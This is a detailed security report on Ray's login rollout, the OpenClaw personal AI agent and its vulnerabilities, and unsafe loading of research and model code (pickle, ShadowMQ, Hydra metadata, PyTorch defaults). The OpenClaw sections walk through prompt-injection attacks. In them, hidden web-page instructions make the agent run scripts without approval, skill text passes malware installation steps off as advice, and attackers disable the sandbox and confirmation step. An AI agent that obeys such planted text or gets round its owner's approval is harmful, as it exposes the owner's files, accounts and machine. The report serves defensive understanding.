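Only partly. At the end of November 2026, the newest release on PyPI was 2.60.1, and Ray's documentation describes the following stages.

| Version | Login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No token login |
| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On when a Python script starts a new cluster on the user's own machine; otherwise it depends on how the user starts Ray |
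| 2.61 (not yet released) | On for every cluster unless the user disables it |

Since version 2.59.0, released on 2 October 2026, a developer who starts a local cluster from a Python script gets a token automatically. But many people start clusters with the command `ray start --head`, particularly when connecting several machines by hand. This command turns on the login only if a token already exists. Otherwise it starts a cluster without a login and writes a warning to the log, which is easy to miss if the cluster seems to be working.

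According to its documentation, Ray 2.61 will close this gap. The head node will refuse to start without a token, and the error message will include instructions for creating one. Users will still be able to turn the login off.

Anyscale had a practical reason to go slowly. Every machine in a cluster, and every computer that sends jobs to it, needs the same token, so a sudden change would have broken working clusters. In 2.59 and 2.60, for example, a worker node with the token already on it still can't join a protected cluster unless the user sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. Version 2.61 should make this easier for people who use Ray's own launcher, which will create the token and copy it to each machine. Still, three years have passed since Anyscale promised a login, and attackers were exploiting its absence for most of that time. Clusters on older versions will stay open until their owners turn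 on the login, upgrade or close the port.

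## OpenClaw: a hobby project adopted within weeks

Ray's developers had years to decide how to protect its users, but OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, became famous about two months after the Austrian software developer Peter Steinberger released it. He started it in November 2025 as a weekend project, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Ma (2026) quotes him in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* as wanting help to "manage his digital life". The agent runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat applications such as WhatsApp. It can read files, write emails, browse the web and shop.

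Steinberger first released OpenClaw as Clawdbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 at the request of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Two days later he renamed it OpenClaw.

### From weekend project to one-click installation

In late January, someone posted about the agent on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. According to the newsletter article *Agents Unleashed*, the project attracted 2 million visitors and millions of installations within days. Mac Mini computers sold out because hobbyists wanted a separate machine for the agent. This protects the files on the owner's main computer, but not the email and other accounts the agent can access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that by 15 February, less than three months after the first commit, the project had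 196,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like.

Fraudsters arrived almost as quickly as users. The security company Tenable reports that when the project was first renamed, scammers seized its old account names on X and GitHub and used them to promote fake cryptocurrency tokens to more than 60,000 followers. Other people published fake Clawdbot extensions for the code editor VS Code, and these extensions installed malware.

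The project's developers openly acknowledged the danger. In their documentation, they called running an agent with shell access "spicy", according to JLW Newsletter's *AI Agents & Security*. A leading maintainer known as Shadow considered the project "far too dangerous" for anyone who didn't understand the command line, and not yet suitable for the general public, according to a message quoted in ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents*.

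Installing OpenClaw took some technical skill, which helped enforce that advice. Then Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud began offering one-click installation, as reported in Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026), and people could run the agent without that skill. Meanwhile, Gartner, a technology advisory firm, was warning about employees who installed it without their employer's knowledge. Steinberger admitted he could no longer maintain the project alone.

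Government responses could also conflict. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that credits its article to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a district of Shenzhen offered subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for work based on OpenClaw. On 8 and 10 March, Chinese government agencies issued security alerts about the same software.

### How a chat message becomes a shell command

Suwansathit and colleagues describe OpenClaw's design in detail. Suppose the owner sends a Telegram message asking the agent to tidy a folder:

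1. An adapter for Telegram checks that the sender is on the owner's list of permitted people. OpenClaw has adapters for 15 messaging platforms.
2. The adapter passes the message to the gateway, a server program that connects all the other parts.
3. The agent's runtime combines the message with standing instructions, installed skills and earlier conversation, and sends everything to a model.
4. The model replies with a shell command. The gateway forwards it to a privileged process on the owner's computer, which compares the command with a list of approved ones.
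5. That process runs the command, either in a Docker container or directly on the computer.

The agent also needs credentials for every service it uses, and Security Boulevard reports that it frequently stored them in plain text. Palo Alto Networks, a security company quoted by Ma, applied Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to the design: the agent can see private data, read material from strangers, and send information out. An attacker who hides instructions in an email might therefore get the owner's files in reply. Palo Alto added the agent's long-term memory as a fourth risk. An attacker could plant fragments there that look harmless separately, and the agent might later assemble them into instructions.

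Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer soon demonstrated an attack that lasted beyond a single conversation. It was one of four OpenClaw incidents between 25 January and 3 February that MITRE (2026) investigated for ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The researchers hid instructions in a web page and imitated the control markers that OpenClaw used to structure the model's input. When the agent read the page, the model ran a script without the owner's approval. The script added instructions to the agent's future prompts, and the researchers could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

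### Control panels open to strangers

OpenClaw's owners manage the agent through a control panel in their browser. In the earliest incident MITRE lists, dated 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of these panels on the public internet. Rekt News identifies him as Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, who had searched Shodan for "Clawdbot Control".

The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the agent's configuration file. By sending the agent requests through the panel's chat box, he also gained full control of its container. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes O'Reilly as warning that an intruder could filter out messages and alter the agent's responses before the owner saw them.

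An OpenClaw gateway could be open to strangers even if its owner had not turned off the login. The gateway automatically approved connections from localhost, which is reasonable for software on a laptop. But some people ran OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from the internet and forwards them to another program, often on the same machine. Unless they configured the proxy correctly, every request seemed to come from localhost, so the gateway approved it.

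Steinberger had built the agent for his own computer and had not originally planned for these owners' way of using it. But reverse proxies are a common way to put programs online, so the mistake was easy to foresee. According to JLW Newsletter, emergency patches in version 2026.1.30 addressed the exposure.

The number of owners who made this mistake is uncertain because the published figures count different things. In the days after O'Reilly's search, a researcher called Raiders found 900 to 1,900 control panels without a login. Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, saw exposed installations grow from about 1,000 to about 21,000 by 31 January, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026). Bitsight, another security company, found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, according to the software company Conflict. The security company CertiK repeats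 a later figure of 135,000.

The three larger figures count installations that outsiders could reach. Some of these would still have required a password, and others may have been decoys, as with Ray. Conflict describes all 30,000 as lacking authentication, which is hard to reconcile with Raiders' much smaller count.

None of the totals shows how many installations an attacker could have taken over. Raiders' count comes closest, suggesting one or two thousand panels in late January. The number may have risen as more people installed OpenClaw, but multiplying Raiders' share by 135,000 would be guesswork. An installation with a working login could also be vulnerable if it ran an old version with a known flaw.

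Owners also faced a risk from Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents posted messages to each other. At the end of January, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said it had 150,000 agents and called the result a "computer security nightmare at scale". A badly configured database at Moltbook left 1.5 million access tokens open to anyone with a browser, according to Adversa AI. Moltbook was a separate platform, so patching OpenClaw would not have prevented the leak.

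### One click to take over a laptop

People who kept OpenClaw on a laptop, as Steinberger had intended, were vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253. MITRE dates this incident to 1 February and describes an attack with four steps:

1. The owner clicks a link to the attacker's web page.
2. The page causes the owner's browser to connect to the gateway on the owner's computer, a technique called cross-site request forgery.
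3. The attacker changes the agent's settings, so that it stops asking the owner to confirm commands and runs them outside the sandbox.
4. The attacker runs shell commands on the owner's computer.

The attack took milliseconds. As in the browser attack on Ray, keeping the software on localhost did not protect the owner. OpenClaw had a sandbox and a confirmation step, but an attacker who reached the gateway could turn both off.

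FAUN.dev, a site for developers, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 2026.1.29 as the fix. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, so the fix probably came out a few days before the date MITRE gives, which left careful owners only those days to update.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe a similar route that started with the model. Some of the agent's tools accepted a gateway address as an argument. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model supply the address of a hostile server, and OpenClaw would send its access token to that server while connecting. With the token, the attacker could log in to the real gateway and add programs to the list of approved commands. The developers had assumed that anyone entitled to run commands should also be able to change the approvals. That makes sense for one owner at a laptop, but it also let anyone with a stolen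 token remove the restriction on which commands could run.

### Skills that ask the owner to install malware

OpenClaw's users share skills through a public library called ClawHub. On 26 January, researchers demonstrated an attack using a skill with a hidden prompt that could make the agent run code on its owner's machine. They exploited weaknesses in the library's programming interface to make the skill seem trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but that figure may include downloads the researchers generated themselves.

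Criminals took advantage of the same trust. Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill called yahoofinance, which promised stock prices but had no function for getting them. According to its instructions, users first had to install a utility. Windows users were to download an archive from GitHub, and Mac users were to copy a command from a text-sharing site. The Mac command displayed a plausible web address but fetched and ran a script from the attacker's server.

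The agent treated the skill's text as if the agent's owner had written it, and passed on the installation steps as its own advice. If the owner followed them, the malware ran outside OpenClaw, so the agent's command checks never applied. A scanner looking for malicious code in the skill would have found only text and links.

The ClawHub skill library grew from about 2,857 skills at the time of the first security audits to more than 10,700, according to the IT company Conscia. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes it as unmoderated when it held about 6,000 skills. The Machine Herald reports that researchers found more than 820 malicious skills among the 10,700, or 7.7%.

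Liu and Wang's survey produced a higher figure, but none of its 31,132 skills came from ClawHub. Liu and Wang collected them from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025, before OpenClaw became popular. They started with 42,447 skills and removed duplicates, very short files, skills in other languages and those whose repositories had disappeared.

Two automated tools then screened the rest. One searched mainly for suspicious patterns in code and instructions, such as commands that download a script and run it immediately. The other looked for signs of prompt injection, exposed passwords and disguised text. Together they selected 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, processed each candidate in full and flagged 8,126, or 26.1% of the skills screened. Its results varied somewhat between runs and between versions of the prompt, so Liu and Wang put the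 true share between 23% and 30%.

In a test on 200 skills, the scanner flagged eight safe skills as vulnerable and missed 11 vulnerable ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, so its estimate of the overall percentage of vulnerable skills is more reliable than any single flag.

The definition is a bigger problem, because Liu and Wang counted skills that stole credentials together with skills that merely failed to specify which version of a library to install. They also counted security-testing tools, which are dangerous by design. Without these tools, the figure falls to 24.8%. Only 5.2% of all the skills had patterns that they considered strong signs of malicious intent. That figure is fairer to compare with ClawHub's 7.7%, though the methods may differ too much to show which source was worse.

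### Where 470 advisories found the flaws

Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by the part of the software at fault.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging adapters | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command approval | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools for commands, files and browsing | 69 | 14.7% |
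| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of the flaws were ordinary mistakes that developers had repeated. Thirteen advisories on the messaging adapters, for example, had the same cause. Users of the chat application Nextcloud Talk have a permanent ID and a display name they can change at any time. OpenClaw accepted either one to identify a user, so if an owner gave "alice" permission to use the agent, any other user could change their display name to "alice" and give it orders.

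The Telegram adapter had a similar problem with usernames, which people can give up and others can then claim. Its developers had written a test to confirm that the adapter accepted usernames, and after the fix the same test confirmed that it rejected them. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen flaws, but the developers had built each adapter separately.

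The command approval system failed because it compared the text of a command with a list, while the shell could interpret that text differently. For instance, OpenClaw blocked the `--compress-program` option for `sort` but not `--compress-prog`, which had the same effect because standard Linux tools accept shortened option names.

OpenClaw also passed settings for its sandbox to Docker without checking them. An attacker who could change those settings could give the container access to Docker's own controls and use them to escape the sandbox. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as evidence that the developers had relied on Docker's default settings and built no protection of their own.

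Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, but that count may understate the problem of prompt injection. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, maintainers close a report without action if the attack uses only prompt injection and doesn't get past a login, policy or sandbox. If the maintainers applied that rule in the spring, the table leaves out many of the attacks that a conventional patch can't fix.

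### Patches, paid staff and a foundation

In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger gives a larger total of 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports that senders had marked critical. He complains about reports that treat the agent's ability to run commands as a vulnerability, and about the many technical-sounding reports that contain nothing exploitable. The maintainers had to sort up to fifteen reports a day, and a written trust model helped them do so. It also let them decide which risks counted as flaws, much as Anyscale had done with Ray.

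They also fixed many real problems, including faulty logins and ways to escape the sandbox. They moved functions from the core program into plugins, so that a flaw in one would affect fewer users, and began testing how the agent behaved with each proposed code change. Steinberger acknowledges that some of this work removed features that were safe for people with a single computer.

Before version 2026.4.23, the OpenClaw agent could change any setting that wasn't on a list of protected settings. The maintainers reversed this default in that version (OSV, 2026). The agent can now change only a short list of settings, mainly for prompts and models, and OpenClaw rejects all other changes. This makes it harder for an attacker who controls the model to turn off the protections around it.

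ClawHub partnered with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to scan skills automatically. The Machine Herald says this led to the removal of thousands of malicious samples. But the scanner also made mistakes that added to the maintainers' work. Of the more than 700 moderation cases they closed in one month, about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills it had wrongly marked as suspicious. Scanning did not stop every attack, either. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new malicious skills, including two that delivered programs for stealing data from Macs.

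All this required more people than a hobby project has. An early version of OpenClaw's security policy, copied in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5*, said the project had no budget to pay for reports. It also named O'Reilly, one of the project's best-known critics, as the person responsible for security.

OpenAI hired Steinberger on 15 February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would remain open source in a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). According to its announcement on OpenClaw's blog, the foundation is a US non-profit with ten named staff, six of them engineers. The University of Michigan is its largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. Red Hat and the Chinese technology company Tencent also assign their own employees to the project.

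Steinberger, now an OpenAI employee, still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions. OpenAI also helps fund the project but has committed to keeping it independent. Users benefit because some people now have the job of fixing flaws, whereas no one had that job for the archived Postgres server after Anthropic retired it.

### Are the later versions safer?

OpenClaw's code is probably more secure than it was, but no test appears to compare early and late versions under the same conditions. The best evidence is an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, which ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises from the project's own account. The auditors confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and the maintainers fixed all those that needed action. Earlier, by April, researchers had found seven critical flaws in the gateway connections alone. The comparison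 is encouraging but rough, since the earlier reports came from many people over several months.

Steinberger also says the number of incoming reports has fallen significantly. Better code could explain the drop, but so could fading interest or a clearer list of complaints the maintainers will reject.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added cloud sessions that several people can share (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). The release included a new sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and stored secrets unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. According to OpenClaw's trust model as of September, the agent runs shell commands without asking for approval by default. The maintainers call this intentional and do not consider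 it a vulnerability.

OpenClaw's intended audience has also widened. In May, its documentation described a personal assistant for one trusted operator. By September, it covered a team whose members trust each other. By default, any agent outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those with other users. This is a risk even when colleagues trust each other, because one of them may ask an agent to read a malicious web page.

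The defaults also weaken Steinberger's reply to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. He objects that the researchers turned off guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access without a sandbox, and presented the results as what ordinary users would get. He has a point about the guardrails, but broad shell access without a sandbox is close to the default set-up in the autumn.

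ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that the agent in version 2026.9.3 could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. This was one blogger's experiment with a small model, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. OpenClaw's built-in security audit warned the blogger that the sandbox was off, so an owner who runs the audit can find and correct the problem.

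In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still warned companies about the agent's access. Attackers now have fewer known ways to break into OpenClaw itself. But if the owner keeps the default settings and the model follows a malicious instruction, the resulting command can still run on the owner's computer without approval.

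## Code released with research papers: what is known of its security

OpenClaw eventually had paid staff and a security audit, but most software that researchers write never attracts that much money or attention. Other people may still build on it, as LangChain did with the method in the PAL paper. Studies of research software cover thousands of projects, but they mostly measure how developers work or what their code looks like, and contain very little about break-ins.

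### Interviews with six research teams

In 2021, Trusted CI, a cybersecurity centre funded by the US National Science Foundation, interviewed teams that develop widely used scientific software. *The State of the Scientific Software World* (Adams, Avila and colleagues, 2021) reports that six of the nine projects approached agreed to take part, including the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. The interviews averaged about an hour and a half. Trusted CI chose projects it had already worked with, so these teams were probably more interested in security than most.

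All six teams used version control, tracked their bugs, and relied on standard cryptography libraries instead of inventing their own. But nearly all lacked a person responsible for security, so they dealt with problems as they came up. Most had not considered who might attack their software and how. Most tested whether the software worked, but only a minority tested its security. About half had no official plan for hearing about flaws in the libraries they used, and one team didn't receive such notices because there were too many. The findings on code review are inconsistent. According to one passage, the teams almost never reviewed code internally, but according to another, most of them reviewed proposed changes.

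Adams and colleagues attribute much of this to how the projects start and how they are funded. One graduate student or staff member writes a small program, other people find it useful, and it grows without a formal design. Grants include little or no money for security, so project leaders tend to see spending on it as a loss to science. Students leave when they graduate, and may take their knowledge of the code with them. Those who stay advance by publishing papers, so they have little reason to maintain old software for a year.

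Trusted CI published its *Guide to Securing Scientific Software* later that year and an expanded edition in 2023. A guide can help a team that doesn't know what to do, but several of the developers interviewed said their projects already had too few people for the work.

### Scores for thousands of repositories

OpenSSF Scorecard is an automated tool that checks a code repository for good security practices, such as requiring a second person to approve changes. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and combines the results, giving more weight to the riskier ones. Hegewald and Beyer (2025), in *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, collected scores for 3,248 research repositories. Most of the repositories came from the *Journal of Open Source Software*, whose reviewers examine the code. Even so, the average score was 3.5, half the 7 that OpenSSF recommends.

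Almost 63% of the repositories scored zero for code review, and about 70% scored zero for protecting their main branches from unwanted changes. The average score for having a security policy, which normally tells people how to report a flaw, was 0.27. About 64% scored zero for maintenance because they were archived or inactive. Lack of maintenance is harmless if the software was meant only to produce one paper's results, but it is a problem if people still rely on it. However, 62.8% had no known unfixed vulnerabilities in their own code or dependencies.

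Earlier research found average Scorecard scores of about 4.8 for projects in the npm and PyPI package indexes. Scorecard has since made several checks stricter, which may explain part of the gap. Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* by scoring 5,937 research repositories alongside 2,575 from the Apache Software Foundation, a well-resourced open-source organisation. They used a language model to sort the research projects by who maintained them.

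| Who maintains the software | Median score |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.7 |
| Universities and other institutions | 2.8 |
| Research groups or labs | 3.1 |
| Communities or foundations | 3.6 |
| Apache projects, for comparison | 3.9 |

Research software run by a community or foundation scored almost as well as Apache's, which suggests that how a project is organised matters more than whether it is for research. However, Scorecard checks only what is in the public repository, and Hegewald and Beyer note that an earlier attempt to predict vulnerabilities from its scores had limited success. They describe their explanations for the low scores, such as a lack of awareness and resources, as speculative. The Trusted CI interviews support those explanations, but they covered only six teams, too few to confirm them for thousands of projects.

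Hegewald and Beyer cite one attack on software that researchers use. For five days in December 2022, people who installed a test version of PyTorch, the most popular library for building AI models, also received a malicious program that searched their machines and sent out sensitive information. The attackers had replaced one of PyTorch's dependencies, so even a research team with a perfect Scorecard result could have installed the malicious program.

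### How loading a file can run a program

Programs often need to save an object, such as a trained model, and restore it later. Turning the object into bytes is called serialization, and rebuilding it is called deserialization. Some formats, such as JSON, contain only data. Python's built-in pickle format is more flexible because a pickle file is really a small program for rebuilding an object, and its instructions can include importing a function and calling it. This class shows how:

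```
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("Hello",))
```

When Python saves a `Greeting` object, it stores the function `print` and the text "Hello". Loading the file then runs `print("Hello")`. An attacker would instead name a function that runs shell commands. That function runs during loading, before the receiving program can inspect the result.

Loading pickled files is harmless if researchers load only files they made themselves, but they also exchange files. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) describes a research tool that checks whether a system satisfies a written specification. To save time, the tool keeps a pickled copy of each specification next to the original and reloads the copy on later runs. An attacker could publish a benchmark that contains an ordinary specification and a malicious copy. The tool compares checksums to confirm that the two match,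 but only after it has loaded the copy, by which time any malicious code in it would already have run.

Rani scanned 1,388 code releases from papers at four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. The conferences award badges for code that is available, works and reproduces the paper's results, but don't require a security check. The scanners produced 132,431 warnings and flagged unsafe deserialization in more releases (611) than any other weakness.

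Rani then examined 250 of the warnings by hand, five for each of the 50 most common types. Of these, 138 were false alarms. Another 102 concerned risky code, but outsiders could not be shown to reach it in its current use. Only 10 were plausible dangers if someone reused the software. These proportions can't be applied to all 132,431 warnings, because the sample gave rare and common types equal weight. But they show why raw scanner counts are a poor measure of how many research projects an attacker could exploit.

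These findings are an even poorer guide to the security of agents. A research script usually runs on its author's machine and reads files the author chose, while an agent such as OpenClaw may read messages and web pages from strangers. One program in the study identifies the software on a remote computer by putting its address into a shell command. This poses little danger when the researcher types the address, but if a developer gives the program to an agent as a tool, an attacker could use prompt injection to supply an "address" that contains a second command.

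Attackers have used pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several discoveries of malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Some of these files stole passwords or opened a connection that let the attacker control the victim's machine.

### ShadowMQ: one unsafe function in six projects

An inference server runs a trained model and answers users' requests. Large models need several processors, so the parts of the server have to exchange data. Several projects used the messaging library ZeroMQ, whose Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. That is reasonable if only the server's own parts can send messages, but these projects didn't check who sent them. Anyone who could reach the connection over a network could run code on the server.

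Oligo Security, which also investigated the attacks on Ray, first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Its researchers then found nearly identical code in other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The vulnerable file in SGLang, an inference server, began with "Adapted from vLLM", a reference to another server with the same flaw. Modular had borrowed from both for its Max Server. By November 2025, the projects had responded as follows.

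| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a cryptographic check on messages in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with a safer format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Did not fix it |

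Sarathi-Serve, a research framework, was the only one of the six with no fix. SGLang's incomplete fixes probably mattered more, because the project listed xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud among its users.

Oligo Security gives good evidence that SGLang and Modular copied the flawed code from vLLM, but none that vLLM copied it from Meta. The Hacker News (2025) traced the whole problem to Meta's code, but Meta's project was only where Oligo's researchers first noticed the flaw. Copying made the flaw slow to remove because Meta's fix did not protect the other projects. vLLM and NVIDIA released their fixes seven months later.

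The researchers demonstrated attacks on the NVIDIA and Modular servers but reported none by criminals. Their scan also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the scan did not show whether the program behind each connection unpickled messages. The number of servers that outsiders could have taken over is therefore unknown.

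### Commands hidden in a model's description

Hugging Face introduced a safer file format, safetensors, in 2022. It stores only a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and a short description called metadata. Loading the file doesn't run any code, but a program still has to use the metadata to assemble the model, and some libraries did this unsafely.

In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same flaw in three libraries made for research: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed metadata to Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra looks up the name listed under `_target_` and calls whatever it finds. The libraries' authors expected the name of one of their own classes, but Hydra accepts any Python function, including `exec`, which runs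 text as code. An attacker could therefore publish a model with this description:

```
_target_: builtins.exec
_args_: ["print('Hello world')"]
```

Loading the model would run whatever code the attacker had written, such as a command to print a greeting. Users had little reason for suspicion, because Hugging Face didn't flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe. The flaw appears to have existed in NeMo since at least 2020.

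Unit 42 notified the developers in April 2025, and they fixed all three libraries before the findings became public. FlexTok's developers updated their code in June, Salesforce updated its code on 31 July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used the flaw.

A simple list of permitted names would not have protected NVIDIA's NeMo. The name `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system` looks like part of NeMo, but it refers to Python's function for running shell commands, because a NeMo module had imported the `os` library. NVIDIA's repair makes NeMo look up the name and check what it refers to. Hydra's developers added a warning to their documentation and wrote a list of forbidden functions, which an attacker can evade with a similar trick. Unit 42 found more than one hundred Python libraries supporting models on Hugging Face, and almost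 50 of them used Hydra, though not necessarily unsafely.

NeMo could also run a stranger's code in other ways. Some new model designs need their own Python files, and Hugging Face's software runs these only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, found that NeMo turned this setting on automatically when importing several kinds of model. NVIDIA received the report in September 2025 and accepted it the following February. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (July 2026) announced another flaw, in how NeMo loaded saved models, which NVIDIA had also fixed. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* page lists a similar problem from September 2026 in MLflow, a tool for managing models. MLflow imported whichever Python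 module a model's description named.

### PyTorch's safer default

Much AI research code depends on PyTorch, so a change to PyTorch can protect people who use research code that nobody maintains. Its `torch.load` function used ordinary pickle by default to restore saved models. In 2022, PyTorch added a safer option, `weights_only=True`, which blocks new imports and allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild a model's weights. PyTorch (2025) made this option the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025.

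In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited a recent attack in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, disrupted model training on a large cluster, partly by putting malicious code in saved model files. PyTorch had warned users about the change since version 2.4 because it would break some existing programs. Files that contained only standard weights still loaded, but those that contained a complete PyTorch model object failed. Files with certain other objects, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, loaded only if the user approved additional functions. Users could restore the old behaviour with `weights_only=False`.

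Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), PyTorch's safe loading option would reject at least one model. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, including automated ones. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned the safe option off so that their models would keep loading. A flair user could therefore install the latest PyTorch and still load models unsafely without having chosen to.

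For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, and found 3,757 of them mentioned in more than 5,000 repositories. They then analysed the recurring ways in which a smaller set of projects used the models. None of these included a check of where the model came from, and developers often disabled security settings or accepted permissive defaults. But a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The Hugging Face scanner also warned about a popular flair model that Kellas and colleagues inspected and found harmless.

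The safe option also had flaws. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, a malicious file could run code despite `weights_only=True` in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Users who had turned the option on before it became the default were therefore still exposed, although PyTorch's documentation had called it safe. Version 2.6 fixed this. Another flaw allowed a file to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code, until version 2.10 fixed it in January 2026. A CISA assessment from that month, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), recorded no exploitation. After the fix, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable.

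Cherny had reported a similar memory flaw to PyTorch in December 2025, and its security team closed the report as out of scope on 29 January. She doesn't say whether version 2.10 fixed the flaw. Even with such flaws, the new default was a considerable improvement, because an attacker who once only had to name a function in a file must now find and exploit a memory error, which takes much more skill.

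The default also has no effect on models that come with their own Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing sites. PyTorch's download service, `torch.hub`, used to run code from unfamiliar repositories after showing only a warning. Since version 2.11, it asks the user to confirm first, according to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*. Nobody is there to confirm when a script runs unattended, so its developer has to decide in advance whether to trust the repository.

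## Technical debt and the path from notebook to production

A script that runs unattended often began as an experiment that its author ran by hand. The shortcuts that made the experiment quick to write are still in the script, and someone has to deal with them later. Software engineers call this deferred work technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. Like a loan, technical debt can be sensible, for instance when a team wants to test an idea before putting much work into it. But the longer the team puts off the repair, the more other code depends on the shortcut and the more work the repair takes.

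Security shortcuts fit the metaphor of technical debt imperfectly. Messy code slows its developers down every week, which reminds them to clean it up, but a missing login causes them no trouble until an attacker finds it.

### Debt in machine-learning systems

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning. They worked at Google and argued, mainly from experience, that machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, and that much of the debt lies in how the parts fit together, where tools that inspect code won't find it. They wrote about maintenance, not attackers, so most of the security consequences below are inferences from their account.

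Glue code moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. Sculley and colleagues thought at least 95% of the code in a mature machine learning system might be glue. Glue ties a system to the peculiarities of one package, which presumably makes a package with a security flaw slower to replace. In an agent, the glue includes the runtime that turns a model's output into commands, so mistakes there can be serious. Most of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concerned this kind of code.

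Glue code for preparing data can grow into what Sculley and colleagues call a pipeline jungle, a tangle of downloads, merges and intermediate files that nobody designed as a whole. They warned that it is difficult to test. It probably also makes it harder to see where strangers' text enters the system. An agent might treat an intermediate file as the company's own data when half of it came from a public web form.

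Developers often leave old experiments in production code as branches that normally never run. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. That was an accident, but an attacker can look for forgotten code that still accepts requests. Google's Agent Development Kit created a similar opening by putting its development assistant online, although the assistant was not obsolete.

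Sculley and colleagues come closest to the cases in the earlier sections when they describe the "prototype smell", where "smell" is programmers' term for a sign of a possible deeper problem. They write that regularly relying on a prototyping environment may indicate that the full-scale system is too hard to change, and that there is a "significant danger" that time pressure will lead the team to use the prototype in production. They don't say that the prototype would lack a login or a sandbox, but the earlier cases suggest that it often will.

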